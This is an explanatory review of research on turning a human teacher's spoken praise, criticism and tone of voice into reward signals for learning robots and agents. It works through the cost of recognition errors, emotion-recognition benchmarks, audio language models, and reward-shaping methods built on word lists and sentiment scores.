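The recogniser did not mistake praise for scolding, or scolding for praise, in either test. It classified 10 of the 14 weak approvals as neutral. Breazeal and Aryananda consider it desirable for a robot to respond only to strong, deliberate remarks, since it should not treat every quiet, friendly remark as a lesson. However, someone who always praises quietly can teach such a robot very little. Repetition helps, because people seldom stopped at one remark and tended to say something like "That's right Kismet. Very good! Good robot!", which gave the program several chances to recognise the praise.

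### What recognition errors cost

Suppose a teacher praises every good action and criticises every bad one, and the robot counts praise as +1 and criticism as −1. With perfect recognition, the average reward is 1 for good actions and −1 for bad ones, a gap of 2. Let p be the share of praise that the program recognises and q the share of criticism it recognises.

If the program can only answer "praise" or "criticism", every miss flips the sign. A good action then earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, and a bad one earns (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q. The gap is

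(2p − 1) − (1 − 2q) = 2(p + q − 1)

If a missed remark counts as neutral and earns 0, a good action earns p, a bad one earns −q, and the gap is

p + q

The gap is 1.47 if misses flip the sign and 1.74 if they count as neutral, using the rates for Kismet's two familiar speakers, 0.76 and 0.975. Kismet's errors fit the second case, as long as the robot gives no reward for soothing or calls for attention. How misses are treated matters much more when recognition is poor, as the counts for the new speakers show.

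| Speakers and strength | Gap if misses flip the sign | Gap if misses count as neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Two familiar speakers | 1.47 | 1.74 |
| New speakers, strong | 1.29 | 1.65 |
| New speakers, medium | −0.53 | 0.73 |
| New speakers, weak | −1.26 | 0.37 |

When p + q is below 1, flipped signs make the gap negative, and the robot comes to prefer the actions its teacher criticised. If misses count as neutral, the gap can shrink almost to zero but cannot become negative.

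Recognition errors make the rewards noisier as well as narrowing the gap between them, so the robot needs more remarks to find out which action earns more. The smaller gap would do little harm if the rewards were otherwise steady. With the familiar speakers' rates, a learner that averages its rewards needs about five and a half times as many remarks for the same confidence if misses flip the sign. This assumes that the errors are independent. In practice, the program may misread a teacher with an unusual way of saying "good" nearly every time, and then more remarks will not help.

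These formulas leave out false praise. If a teacher calls the robot's name equally often whatever it is doing, the calls misclassified as praise raise the reward of every action equally, so the gap between rewards stays the same. If she calls mostly when it wanders off, the misclassified calls reward it for wandering off.

### Recognising emotion in natural speech

Breazeal and Aryananda chose their measurements by hand, but most current systems start from a large neural network that has already learned to represent speech. *Self-supervised* models such as WavLM and HuBERT learn from unlabelled recordings by predicting hidden parts of the sound. Whisper, another common starting point, learned by transcribing speech. Researchers then add a small network and train it on clips that people have labelled for emotion.

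Naini, Goncalves and colleagues (2025), in *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions*, report on a competition to recognise emotion in spontaneous speech from people the systems had not heard in training. The clips came from podcasts, and at least five people rated each one. In one of the two tasks, systems predicted these people's ratings of arousal, valence and dominance, which is how much in control the speaker seems to feel. The organisers scored them by the *concordance correlation coefficient* (CCC):

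CCC = 2 × cov(x, y) / [var(x) + var(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²]

where x stands for the predictions, y for the human ratings, and cov and var for covariance and variance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Ordinary correlation ignores predictions that are all too high or too close together, but the CCC penalises them.

*Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry, which combined a system built on WavLM with one built on Whisper and a text model. It scored 0.683 for arousal, 0.642 for valence and 0.498 for dominance. Valence matters most for telling praise from criticism, and on that measure the entry only slightly beat the organisers' baseline of 0.623.

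Joy and anger both make a voice louder and higher, so wording can help tell them apart. When Lertpetchpun and colleagues added a text model to their WavLM system, the score on their validation clips rose from 0.700 to 0.733 for valence and from 0.653 to 0.669 for arousal. The mix of training clips made a bigger difference to valence. Neutral and happy clips far outnumbered fearful or disgusted ones, and training on equal numbers of each emotion raised the valence score from 0.557 to 0.733, while arousal hardly changed. Valence scored higher than arousal on these clips, so its disadvantage depends partly on how researchers train and test a system.

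A valence CCC of 0.64 implies a correlation of at least 0.64. If predictions and ratings both follow bell curves centred on neutral, then at a correlation of 0.64 they fall on the same side of neutral roughly 72% of the time. A robot that used only the sign of the prediction would then have p = q = 0.72 and a gap of about 0.88 instead of 2. It could do better by ignoring predictions close to neutral, where most of the sign errors occur.

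The competition's other task was to name which of eight emotions a clip expressed. *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a macro-F1 score just above 0.4 beat more than 95% of submissions. Macro-F1 gives each emotion equal weight and penalises both missed clips and false alarms. Random guessing would score about 0.125, because the test had equal numbers of clips for each emotion. Even the people who labelled the data did not settle on a single emotion for 19% of the training clips.

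These results look much worse than Kismet's 82%, but the task is harder because the speakers are strangers talking naturally, not two familiar women exaggerating for a robot. It is also a different task because, as Breazeal and Aryananda point out, listeners can tell little about what a speaker intends from the emotion in their voice. A podcast guest can sound happy without approving of anything, and a teacher can sound angry about a phone call.

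Naini and colleagues found that combining speech models with text models worked best. *Abhinaya* uses two speech models, two text models and one model that takes both speech and text. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) describes it as having the best published results on the challenge's emotion-naming task. Combining speech and text makes sense for everyday remarks, because the words and the voice usually convey the same feeling.

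Spoken praise or criticism can mislead a learner when its tone and wording disagree. *When Tone and Words Disagree* (2026) gives the example of someone saying "Well done—now we're both trapped" in an angry voice. A system built on Whisper gives more weight to the meaning of "well done" and predicts happiness. HuBERT and WavLM detect the anger, but their representations mix it with the sounds of the words, so the prediction is ambiguous. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026) tested a range of current speech models and found that most did well on standard collections of emotional speech but lost accuracy on clips where tone and wording conflicted. A good score on a standard test may therefore depend heavily on the words.

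### Whether audio language models use tone

An *audio language model* connects a speech encoder to a large language model so that a user can ask questions about a recording. Instead of building a recogniser, a designer could ask such a model whether the speaker sounded pleased. This works only if the model uses the voice as well as the words.

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called LISTEN to test this. It has 7,939 multiple-choice questions about which emotion a speaker is expressing. In some clips the wording is neutral and only the voice carries emotion, as when an actor says "It's eleven o'clock" angrily. In others the wording matches the voice or conflicts with it, as in sarcasm. Some clips contain only sounds such as laughs and sighs. Chen and colleagues tested five models that accept audio. The table shows the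 percentage of correct answers for two of them and the score for always choosing the most common emotion.

| Clips | Commonest emotion | Gemini 2.5 Pro, audio | Gemini 2.5 Pro, audio and transcript | Qwen3-Omni-30B, audio | Qwen3-Omni-30B, audio and transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 16.9 | 34.9 | 41.7 | 29.3 | 25.3 |
| Matching wording | 26.5 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 42.4 | 43.1 |
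| Conflicting wording | 39.0 | 36.9 | 42.6 | 37.4 | 39.1 |
| No words | 32.6 | 15.7 | – | 21.0 | – |

The results for neutral wording show that the models got some information from the voice. But when wording and voice matched, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.8% from the transcript alone, and adding the recording raised its score by only 1.4 points. When wording and voice conflicted, most scores were no better than always choosing the most common emotion would give. All five models scored worse than that on laughs and sighs, which is a problem for a robot whose teacher uses these sounds to show approval or disapproval.

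Supplying a transcript can also make a model less accurate. On the clips with neutral wording, another model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, fell from 34.0% to 19.8% correct when it received the transcript along with the sound, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved. A designer would have to test each model with and without the transcript.

A year later, models still tended to follow the text. Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, gave six audio models recordings together with text that contradicted the voice, such as cheerful text with an angry voice, or a statement that the speaker was male with a recording of a woman. On average, the answers followed the text 78% of the time, partly because some models get little information from the voice. One of the six, Baichuan-Omni-1.5, did worse than chance at naming emotions from sound alone.

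Other models encode the information in the voice, but it has little effect on their answers. Banerjee and colleagues examined Qwen2-Audio, which relied on text most heavily among the models that could do the task from sound. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity identified the speaker's gender with 100% accuracy, even though the model's answers followed false written claims about it. When the researchers blocked the model's middle layers from using the false claim while it wrote a free-form answer, the share of answers that followed the text fell from 100% to 38%. However, gender is much easier to detect than approval, so this doesn't show that the model represents a teacher's displeasure equally well.

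Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, looked for where four audio models lose information about tone. They used recordings of the same speaker saying the same or nearly the same words in different tones: happy or sad, neutral or angry, questioning or stating. In one model, Phi-4-multimodal, much of the emotional information disappeared before it reached the language model. In the other three, it arrived largely intact. Peng and Nuchged could read the correct tone from the late layers in eight of eleven combinations of model and type of contrast. In seven of those eight, the model's answers still used the tone less than when the prompt described it in words.

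Peng and Nuchged could also change the model's answers by adding the internal pattern for one tone to a single layer. This made the model more likely to report that tone in general, rather than correcting only the clips it had got wrong, so a robot adjusted this way to notice annoyance would probably also find it in neutral remarks. It may be safer to train a small classifier on the model's internal representation and use its output directly. Peng and Nuchged used such classifiers for their measurements. At the point where speech enters the language model, the classifiers identified the emotion correctly in 69% to 92% of clips for the three models that preserved it. Much of that speech was acted, though. To find out whether the method can also pick up a tired "good", a designer would need recordings of people teaching a robot.

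## Turning tone of voice into reward

In 2007, Kim and Scassellati trained the humanoid robot Nico to wave using only the tone of one tutor's voice. Each wave was a swing of the elbow, and Nico chose among nine combinations of amplitude (how wide the swing is) and frequency (how fast it repeats). The tutor reacted aloud to each wave. One program separated speech from background noise, and another labelled it as approval or disapproval. Nico then used *Q-learning*, which keeps an estimate, Q(s,a), of the value of each action a in state s, and moves it towards the latest reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

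The labelling program was a *nearest-neighbour classifier*. It reduced each remark to 15 measurements of prosody. To label a new remark, it found the three earlier examples from the tutor with the closest measurements and took their majority label. Three neighbours and two labels always produce a majority, so the program could never output "unsure", and every error labelled praise as criticism or criticism as praise. A more cautious version could give a reward only when all three neighbours agreed.

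Nico learned the wave that its tutor wanted, so tone can be enough to teach a simple preference. But the conditions were easy, because there were only nine waves and both programs had already learned from that tutor's speech.

### Collecting examples of a new owner's voice

A new robot has no labelled recordings of its owner. Recording praise and scolding in advance doesn't fully solve this, because people sound different when they are really reacting to a robot. In *Learning to Understand Expressions of Approval and Disapproval through Game-Based Training Tasks* (2009), Austermann and Yamada collected natural reactions by having Sony's robot dog, AIBO, pretend to learn games whose rules it already had. In one game it had to find the picture that matched a sample, and in another it turned over cards to find pairs. It made good and bad moves on purpose. A remark after a good move was probably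 approval, so the robot could label its own examples without understanding the words.

The program grouped remarks that sounded like the same phrase, and separately grouped remarks with similar prosody. It then linked each group to approval or disapproval with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a 1972 model of how animals learn associations:

ΔV = αβ(λ − V_all)

V is the strength of the link between one cue, such as a certain melody, and approval. The learning rates α and β set how fast V changes, λ is 1 if the cue is present when approval occurs, and V_all is the combined strength of all the cues. Suppose an owner always strokes the robot's head when pleased, and the link between stroking and approval has reached 0.9. If a new phrase then accompanies the stroking, the robot has only the remaining 0.1 to learn from, so it keeps relying mainly on the stroking.

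Ten Japanese speakers took part, using speech, touch and gesture as they liked. When Austermann and Yamada tested the program on remarks held back from each person's recordings, it identified 84.3% correctly from tone alone, 83.5% from the words alone and 88.2% from touch alone. All three together gave 96.0%. A modern speech recogniser would probably do better on the words, because this program had no dictionary. The tone measurements included the energy in several frequency bands, which differs between speech sounds, so the result for tone alone may partly reflect the words.

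An accuracy of 84% is fairly useful in a problem as small as Nico's. Suppose the tutor likes exactly one of the nine waves and the recogniser's errors are independent. After one try of each wave, the right wave alone has the best record only 21% of the time, because the recogniser mistakes disapproval for approval on an average of 1.3 of the eight wrong waves. This rises to 77% after three tries of each wave, and to 93% after five tries, or 45 remarks.

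Self-labelling depends on the owner being able to judge a move at once. Austermann and Yamada also tried it with Connect Four, where a good move is less obvious. On a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), participants rated the statement that the robot had understood their feedback at an average of 2.90 for Connect Four and 1.27 for matching pictures. In Connect Four they weren't sure what to praise, so a robot that relied on their judgement would have mislabelled some of their remarks.

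### Whether tone shows how good an action was

Both robots classified a remark only as approval or disapproval and discarded its strength. Knierim and colleagues used the grid game with the nut, the squirrel and the bombs to investigate whether the tone of a "yes" or "no" also shows how good or bad the action was.

The researchers first had to get teachers to speak expressively. In early trials with a robot that followed a fixed route, teachers restrained their tone, apparently because it didn't affect the robot. A robot that responded to tone would have solved this, but designing one required knowing how teachers use tone. The researchers therefore had a second person secretly control the robot. In each of 14 pairs, the teacher saw the whole game, while the hidden operator saw only an empty grid, heard the teacher's voice and steered with the arrow keys. The robot moved every 1.25 seconds.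 Teachers could say only "yes" and "no", and were told to speak as if to a two-year-old because the robot would be sensitive to how they said it.

"No" was louder than "yes" for 13 of the 14 teachers. For seven of them, the two words also differed in pitch. Some of the loudness difference may come from the words themselves, since the researchers averaged the volume over the whole word and "yes" ends in a hiss, which is usually quieter than a vowel.

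A program that uses loudness as the size of the reward has to allow for a teacher saying "no" more loudly than "yes". Suppose her "no" is 1.6 times as loud as her "yes", and she responds to one action with "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. Counting the words as +1 and −1 gives the action an average reward of 0.2. Multiplying each word by its relative loudness changes the average to 0.6 − 0.64 = −0.04, so an action she mostly approves of looks slightly bad. The program would avoid this problem if it compared the loudness of each "no" with her other "no"s, and of each "yes" with her other "yes"es.

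The link between tone and the quality of the action was weak. Loudness correlated significantly with the action's advantage for three of the 14 teachers, positively for two (0.15 and 0.25) and negatively for the third (−0.25), but the relationship was not reliable across the whole group (p = 0.23). Pitch correlated with advantage for one teacher, but not reliably across the group (p = 0.51). Neither the length of the words nor their repetition correlated with advantage for any teacher.

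Even the positive correlations are weak evidence about tone. Before calculating them, Knierim and colleagues multiplied each measurement by +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". A teacher who always chose the right word but never varied her volume would still show a positive correlation between "loudness" and advantage. To isolate tone, the researchers would have had to compare loud and soft instances of the same word. The correlations are also surprisingly low, given that they include the words. Perhaps many remarks were about the robot's next move, or arrived too late for the move they were matched with.

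The more a participant's job involved teaching or training, the fewer steps the robot needed relative to the shortest route (r = −0.68). Owning a pet made no significant difference.

### Adding tone to TAMER

Knierim and colleagues then gave the recorded remarks to TAMER, the method that learns to predict a teacher's feedback. One version received only the words. The other also received a single number for tone, which combined loudness, energy and pitch, adjusted for the teacher's normal reading voice. The researchers scored each version by the number of states in which it chose a best possible move.

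For three of the four teachers tested, the version with tone did significantly better. The average over all four was also higher, but with so few teachers the difference was not significant. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that tone helps, because both versions received the same words.

The evidence is still thin. The researchers used only the four sessions with complete logs, one from each teacher. TAMER also learned from recordings of moves that the hidden operator had caused, so it never acted on its own mistaken predictions and no teacher had a chance to correct them. And since nearly every teacher said "no" more loudly than "yes", some of the gain may have come from giving criticism more weight than praise. A useful third version to test would give the word "no" a fixed, heavier weight and ignore tone.

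### A player who talks while demonstrating

In their second study, Knierim and colleagues recorded one person playing three Atari games, *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders*, for ten minutes each. The player said only "yes" and "no", and knew that a learner would later use both the keystrokes and the voice. Some remarks reacted to events and others anticipated them, so the researchers matched each remark with the points scored within half a second of it.

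The player said "yes" far more often than "no", and "no" mostly marked rare events such as losing a life. "No" was again louder. Pitch did not distinguish the two words, but a higher-pitched "yes" tended to go with a larger gain in points, and a higher-pitched "no" with a worse result. These correlations were significant in two of the three games. Loudness and energy showed no consistent pattern, whereas in the first study loudness had shown more of a link than pitch. The useful feature may depend on the person or the task, or some of these correlations may be due to chance, since the researchers examined several features in each study.

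They used the finding to extend T-REX, an existing method that learns a reward model from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. The model scores every moment of play, and R is the sum of its scores over a stretch of play. For a stretch i from a worse demonstration and a stretch j from a better one, the training error, or *loss*, is

−log [exp(R_j) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j))]

The loss is 0.31 if the model gives the better stretch a score of 3 and the worse one a 2, and 1.31 if it swaps the scores. Training adjusts the model to reduce these losses. A reinforcement learner then plays the game to maximize the predicted reward.

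Knierim and colleagues added a second term, the *contrastive audio loss*, multiplied by a weight α. It applies to a pair of clips, m and n, in which the player said the same word:

CAL = −log { exp[sim(Rₘ, Rₙ) / tₘₙ] / Σₖ exp[simₖ / tₖ] }

The similarity of the two clips depends on how close their predicted rewards are:

sim(Rₘ, Rₙ) = 1 / (1 + |Rₘ − Rₙ|)

It is 1 if the predictions are equal, 0.5 if they differ by one point and 0.2 if they differ by four. The sum in the denominator runs over N other pairs, each with one "yes" clip and one "no" clip. To make the loss small, the model has to predict similar rewards for two "yes" clips or two "no" clips, and different rewards for a "yes" clip and a "no" clip.

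Pitch comes in through the *temperature* t, which controls how much a given similarity counts:

tₘₙ = t₀ + |pₘ − pₙ|

Here pₘ and pₙ are the average pitches of the two remarks, and t₀ is a small constant that keeps the temperature from reaching zero. The program rescales the pitch differences within each batch of clips. The numerator contributes −sim/t to the loss, so each unit increase in similarity lowers this term by 1/t. If t₀ is 0.5, two "yes" clips with a pitch difference of 0.1 have a temperature of 0.6, and two with a difference of 0.5 have a temperature of 1. The incentive to give similar rewards is 1.67 times as strong for the first pair as for the second.

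The table shows the correlations between pitch and points, with an asterisk for the significant ones, and the game scores of the trained agents.

| Game | Correlation for "yes" | Correlation for "no" | T-REX | T-REX with audio loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.13 | −0.12 | 414 | 663 | +60% |
| Seaquest | 0.20* | −0.77* | 679 | 704 | +4% |
| Space Invaders | 0.37* | −0.38* | 1,235 | 1,781 | +44% |

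The scores rose in all three games, but these results can't show that tone was responsible. Plain T-REX received neither the words nor the tone, so the gain could come entirely from knowing where the player said "yes" and "no". Knierim and colleagues don't report a version that used only the words, which they could have produced by holding the temperature constant. Shuffling the pitches among the remarks would also have been a good control.

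The differences between games also suggest that the gains came from the words more than the tone. *Ms. Pac-Man* had the largest relative gain but no significant correlation between pitch and points, while *Seaquest* had by far the strongest single correlation but hardly any gain. The player also said "yes" for the largest share of the time in *Ms. Pac-Man*, which gave the learner more labelled clips there. This is only weak evidence, because there were just three games and the strong *Seaquest* correlation was for "no", which the player seldom said.

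Each score is the best of three training runs, averaged over 30 plays. Choosing the best run can make an unreliable method look better than a steady one that is equally good on average. If runs follow a bell curve, the best of three averages about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. The researchers also chose pitch because it correlated with points in these same recordings, so a second player might have needed a different feature.

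### Words for the sign, tone for the size

Knierim and colleagues conclude that the words mainly show whether the reward is high or low, while tone shows its scale. This fits the psychological finding that listeners judge arousal from the voice and valence more from the words. It also fits the Atari recordings, in which pitch did not distinguish "yes" from "no" but tended to rise with the size of the gain or loss.

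But the teachers in Knierim and colleagues' experiments could use only two words, "yes" and "no", so the words were bound to give the sign of the reward, positive or negative. When people chose their own words for the AIBO, tone alone separated approval from disapproval about as well as the words did. Nico learned the sign from its tutor's tone alone. Loudness also separated "yes" from "no" in both of Knierim and colleagues' studies, so the voice carried information about the sign there too.

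The contrastive audio loss does not implement the division either. Swapping every "yes" and "no" in the recordings would leave the loss unchanged, because it uses the words only to determine whether two clips match. The model has to learn which group is the good one from the rankings of the demonstrations. The loss also does not give a high-pitched "yes" more reward than a low-pitched one. It encourages similar rewards for every pair of "yes" clips, but less strongly when their pitches differ.

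A more direct design would take +1 or −1 from the words and multiply it by a positive number from the tone, say between 0.5 and 1.5. Misreading the tone could then exaggerate or weaken a lesson but not reverse it. Tone unrelated to the action would still slow learning. Suppose an action draws "yes" 80% of the time, and the multiplier varies only with the teacher's mood, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The learner then needs about 39% more remarks to estimate the action's average reward as precisely as it could from the words alone. With correlations as weak as those in the grid game, a designer should check that a teacher's tone is informative before using it.

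This design also needs accurate speech recognition, which is not guaranteed in a room with a robot. When Saran and colleagues ran Google's speech recogniser on their recordings of people demonstrating tasks, its word error rate was 37% for people doing the task themselves and 59% for people moving the robot's arm. Recognisers have improved since 2022, but when a remark is only partly heard, its tone may still be a better guide than its words to whether the reward should be positive or negative.

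A fixed rule such as "loud means bad" would not be a safe substitute. Saran and colleagues had expected people to speak more emphatically when something went wrong, as they do when a speech recogniser misunderstands them. On most vocal measures, people were instead more expressive when the demonstration was going well. Unlike the teachers in the grid game, however, they were commenting on their own work.

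### Laughter and other reactions

Few researchers have trained robots on the tone of a teacher's voice since then, and most recent systems that learn from people's reactions use other signals. Laughter is the nearest vocal relative. Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018), in *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot*, describe a robot that learned which kinds of joke, grimace and funny noise a listener liked. A program estimated the probability that the listener was smiling from video and the probability of laughter from sound, and the reward was

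R = ½ × average smile + ½ × average laughter

Both averages covered only the time from the punchline to the end of the joke. For a grimace or a noise, the program averaged the readings from the start. It left out the laughter readings until it detected a laugh, so the silence before a short laugh did not lower the average. If the smile reading averaged 0.6 and the laughter reading 0.9, the joke earned a reward of 0.75. With the same smile and no laugh, it earned 0.3.

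In a study with 24 people, the learning robot did significantly better than a version that did not learn. Weber and colleagues also found signs that listeners form an opinion early and seldom revise it, so such a robot has to learn fast. The experiment doesn't show how much the laughter contributed beyond the smiles. The task also suits this kind of reward unusually well, because the goal was to make people laugh and the designers knew in advance when each punchline would come, which solves most of the credit assignment problem. In other tasks, laughter may not mean approval, since someone who laughs when a robot drops a cup probably doesn't want it to drop another.

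*Adaptive Interaction Style Modulation via Reinforcement Learning and Prompted Language Generation* (Tamantini, Beraldo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an assistive robot should choose between a neutral and an enthusiastic way of speaking based on the user's emotions. The robot would record the user's speech only to transcribe it, and the paper suggests reading emotion from the face, posture or signals such as heart rate. The reward is the average valence of the user's emotions during a turn, and a style counts as successful if this is at least as high as in the previous turn, even if the user is still unhappy. The researchers have so far tested only whether a language model can produce the two styles, not whether the robot learns to choose between them.

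Other researchers take the reward from brain activity, as in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025). *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) studied 12 people and found that a program that decoded their reactions only moderately well could still train a simulated robot almost as well as a detailed, hand-written reward could. This is encouraging for learning from the voice, because voice recognisers also make many mistakes, though their errors may be less evenly spread.

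Some new systems use only approval and disapproval as feedback. In *Making Human-Robot Interaction Emotionally Appropriate with Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Manaseryan and Kennington (2026) trained Cozmo, a small toy-like robot, to show emotions that suited the conversation. One tutor gave it yes-or-no feedback on 542 turns over about nine hours, approving of 66.7% of its expressions in the first session and 94.9% in the eighteenth. Six of ten new people then agreed that the robot's emotions matched its speech, whereas none had agreed for the version without live training. Manaseryan and Kennington call yes-or-no feedback "a coarse signal" unsuited to use outside the laboratory, and they plan to try more natural kinds of feedback.

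To tell a meek "no" from a shouted one inside a longer sentence, a program has to know exactly where the word starts and ends. In *Toward Real Time Word Based Prosody Recognition* (2024), Tilson and Förster took a recording of someone talking to a childlike robot and compared a commercial speech recogniser's word boundaries with boundaries marked by hand. The recogniser left out about 30% of the words' actual duration, and about 32% of the duration it assigned to words lay outside them. One misplaced boundary often shifted the boundaries of the words after it, so the program could measure the pitch and loudness of the wrong word. Tilson and Förster suspect that recognisers make these errors because people pronounce words unusually when they talk to children or childlike robots. A program can avoid the problem by measuring a short remark as a whole, as Nico's did, but a longer sentence may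 praise one thing and criticise another.

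## Turning the words of a remark into reward

A program can get a usable reward from a sentence while ignoring most of it. The simplest method looks up one word in a list. Other methods score how positive the whole phrase is, or identify what the speaker approves or disapproves of. More recently, researchers have given the whole remark to a language model. All of these methods start from a transcript, so they lose the tone of voice.

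### A list of words with fixed values

In *Dynamic Reward Shaping* (2010), Tenorio-Gonzalez, Morales and Villaseñor-Pineda taught a simulated robot to find its way to a goal by speaking to it as it moved. Their program gave each word on a short list a fixed value, such as +100 for "excellent" and −10 for "bad". At each step the robot took an action, received the task's own reward r, and added the value f of any listed word that the teacher had said:

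R = r + f

It then revised its estimates using R, as an ordinary reinforcement learner would use r. *Reward shaping* is the usual name for adding extra reward like this to speed up learning. It helps most when the task's own reward is rare. A robot that earns points only at the goal may wander for a long time before it learns that any of its moves were good, but a teacher can say "good" at the first correct turn.

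A robot that learns this way can cope with some errors in speech recognition. Suppose "good" is worth +10, "bad" −10, "excellent" +100, "terrible" −100 and reaching the goal +100. If the recogniser misses one "good" in five, the average value of a "good" falls from 10 to 8. If it mistakes those for "bad", the average falls to 6. The average stays positive in both cases. Confusing strong words does more damage, because "terrible" heard as "excellent" is an error of 200 points, twice what the goal is worth. Fixed values also cause trouble with a generous teacher, since a single "excellent" on the way earns as much as reaching the goal.

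Extra reward can change which behaviour earns the most. Ng, Harada and Russell described a kind that never does in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer gives every state s a *potential* φ(s), a number for how promising the state is, and a move from s to s′ earns the extra reward

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the potential is 0 at the start, 5 halfway down the corridor and 10 beside the door, and there is no discounting. Walking to the door earns 5 and then another 5. Turning back from the door costs 5, so a detour gains nothing. With discounting, the extra rewards over the first two steps are

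[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] = γ²φ(s₂) − φ(s₀)

The potential of the state in between cancels out, and the same happens on a route of any length, leaving only γⁿφ(sₙ) − φ(s₀) after n steps. The robot can't change where it started, and the designer can set the potential to 0 wherever the task ends. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the policy that was best without shaping is still the best.

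A list of words gives no such guarantee. A teacher who says "good" when the robot steps forward may say nothing when it steps back, so the robot could collect praise by going back and forth. A designer could restore the guarantee by using the remarks to set the potentials. For instance, φ(s) could be the average value of the teacher's remarks when the robot arrived in s. These averages would change during training, but the terms still cancel if the program subtracts the same value when the robot leaves a state that it added when the robot entered. However, a potential depends only on where the robot is, so it can't represent comments on how the robot moved, which teachers often make.

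### A score for the whole phrase

A robot that recognises only a short list of praise words can't learn from a phrase outside the list, such as "nicely done". In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Table Balancing Robot*, Jeon, Kim and Kang (2021) instead used a commercial sentiment analyser, which can score any phrase. A speech recogniser transcribed the remark, and the analyser gave it a score between −1 and +1. "Well done" scored 0.8, "fine" 0.6, "try again" −0.5 and "that is not how you do it" about −0.7. The program added this score to the task's reward. If the recogniser couldn't make out the remark, the program used the task's reward alone.

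A NAO, a small humanoid robot, had to keep a small table level while a person held the other side. It viewed the table through its camera and bent or straightened its knees to one of five levels. It learned with a *deep Q-network*, a neural network that takes in an image and estimates the value of each action. The reward was 0.5 for levelling the table, −0.3 for leaving it tilted, and −0.5 for a response that made no sense for the person's movement. Jeon and colleagues trained the robot in simulation, with a person speaking into a microphone, and ran the physical robot as a demonstration.

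Each run lasted 20,000 episodes, and the trainer commented on only 100 of them. In one version, the trainer gave all 100 remarks in a row at the start. In another, the trainer gave them in groups of ten, one group every 2,000 episodes. The results table shows how many of 30 runs per setting ended with a policy that always levelled the table. The *optimiser* is the procedure that adjusts the network's weights after each error.

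| Optimiser | No remarks | 100 remarks at the start | 10 remarks every 2,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 73% | 96% | 60% |
| SGD | 80% | 86% | 80% |
| Adadelta | 63% | 76% | – |
| Adagrad | 43% | 56% | – |

With Adam, the early remarks raised the number of successful runs from 22 to 29, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. The other optimisers also improved, but by only two to four runs each. Over all four optimisers, 95 of 120 runs succeeded with early remarks and 78 of 120 without.

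The evidence that spaced remarks do harm is weaker. With Adam they lowered the number of successful runs from 22 to 18, a difference that could easily arise by chance, and with SGD they made no difference. But there is a reason to expect some harm. By the middle of training, the network has learned that levelling the table earns 0.5. If the trainer now says "well done", the same result earns 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, and the extra 0.8 counts as an error in the network's estimate. Ten episodes later, the reward is back to 0.5. Jeon and colleagues saw spikes in the network's error when the remarks were spaced out, and they think these spikes disturbed the learning. After early remarks, by contrast, the network has 19,900 uninterrupted episodes to correct any inflated estimates.

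The experiment provides little evidence about what a robot can learn from words, because the trainer praised the robot when the table was level and criticised it otherwise, and the task's own reward already contained this information. The remarks only strengthened the first 100 rewards, so doubling those rewards might have worked as well. Jeon and colleagues also took their phrases, half positive and half negative, from sentiment dictionaries and a collection of classroom English. A trainer's spontaneous comments might have been harder to score. Even on these phrases, the recogniser was right 86% of the time and the sentiment analyser 96%. If their errors are independent, about 83% of the remarks were processed correctly at both steps.

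### Separating advice from warnings

People who explain a task often say what to do in situations the learner hasn't reached yet. The sentiment score of such an explanation can't serve as a reward, because there is no behaviour yet to reward. In *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*, Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2017) instead used the score to sort explanations into advice and warnings. Their agent played a version of the video game *Mario Bros.*, in which a character runs to the right, collects coins and avoids enemies and chasms. The program treated positive or neutral explanations, such as "Jump on enemies", as advice and negative ones, such as "It would be bad to walk right into an enemy", as warnings.

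The researchers asked five people to explain the game in their own words, then to name one good action for each object. Nobody mentioned a distance or a speed, so the agent had to learn when the advice applied. It did this by temporarily assigning a value of +2,000 to each advised action and −2,000 to each action it was warned against, both far larger in size than any reward in the game. Suppose someone advises moving right for coins and jumping right for enemies, and warns against moving left near coins and walking right into enemies. When a coin and an enemy are both on the screen, the agent adds up the values for each action.

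| Action | Because of the coin | Because of the enemy | Starting total | Total after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump right | 0 | +2,000 | 2,000 | 60 |
| Move right | +2,000 | −2,000 | 0 | −40 |
| Move left | −2,000 | 0 | −2,000 | −1 |

At first the agent jumps right, as the person wanted. It does this for a set number of encounters with an object in a given position, such as 25, while tracking the game's real rewards. It then drops the temporary values and relies on what it has learned. In this example, what it has learned reverses the ranking of the other two actions, because missing a coin matters much less than running into an enemy.

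A misread sentence therefore does less harm than it would as a reward. A wrong sign gives the agent a bad start but does not change the points it later collects. When one of the researchers deliberately gave harmful advice, the agent recovered.

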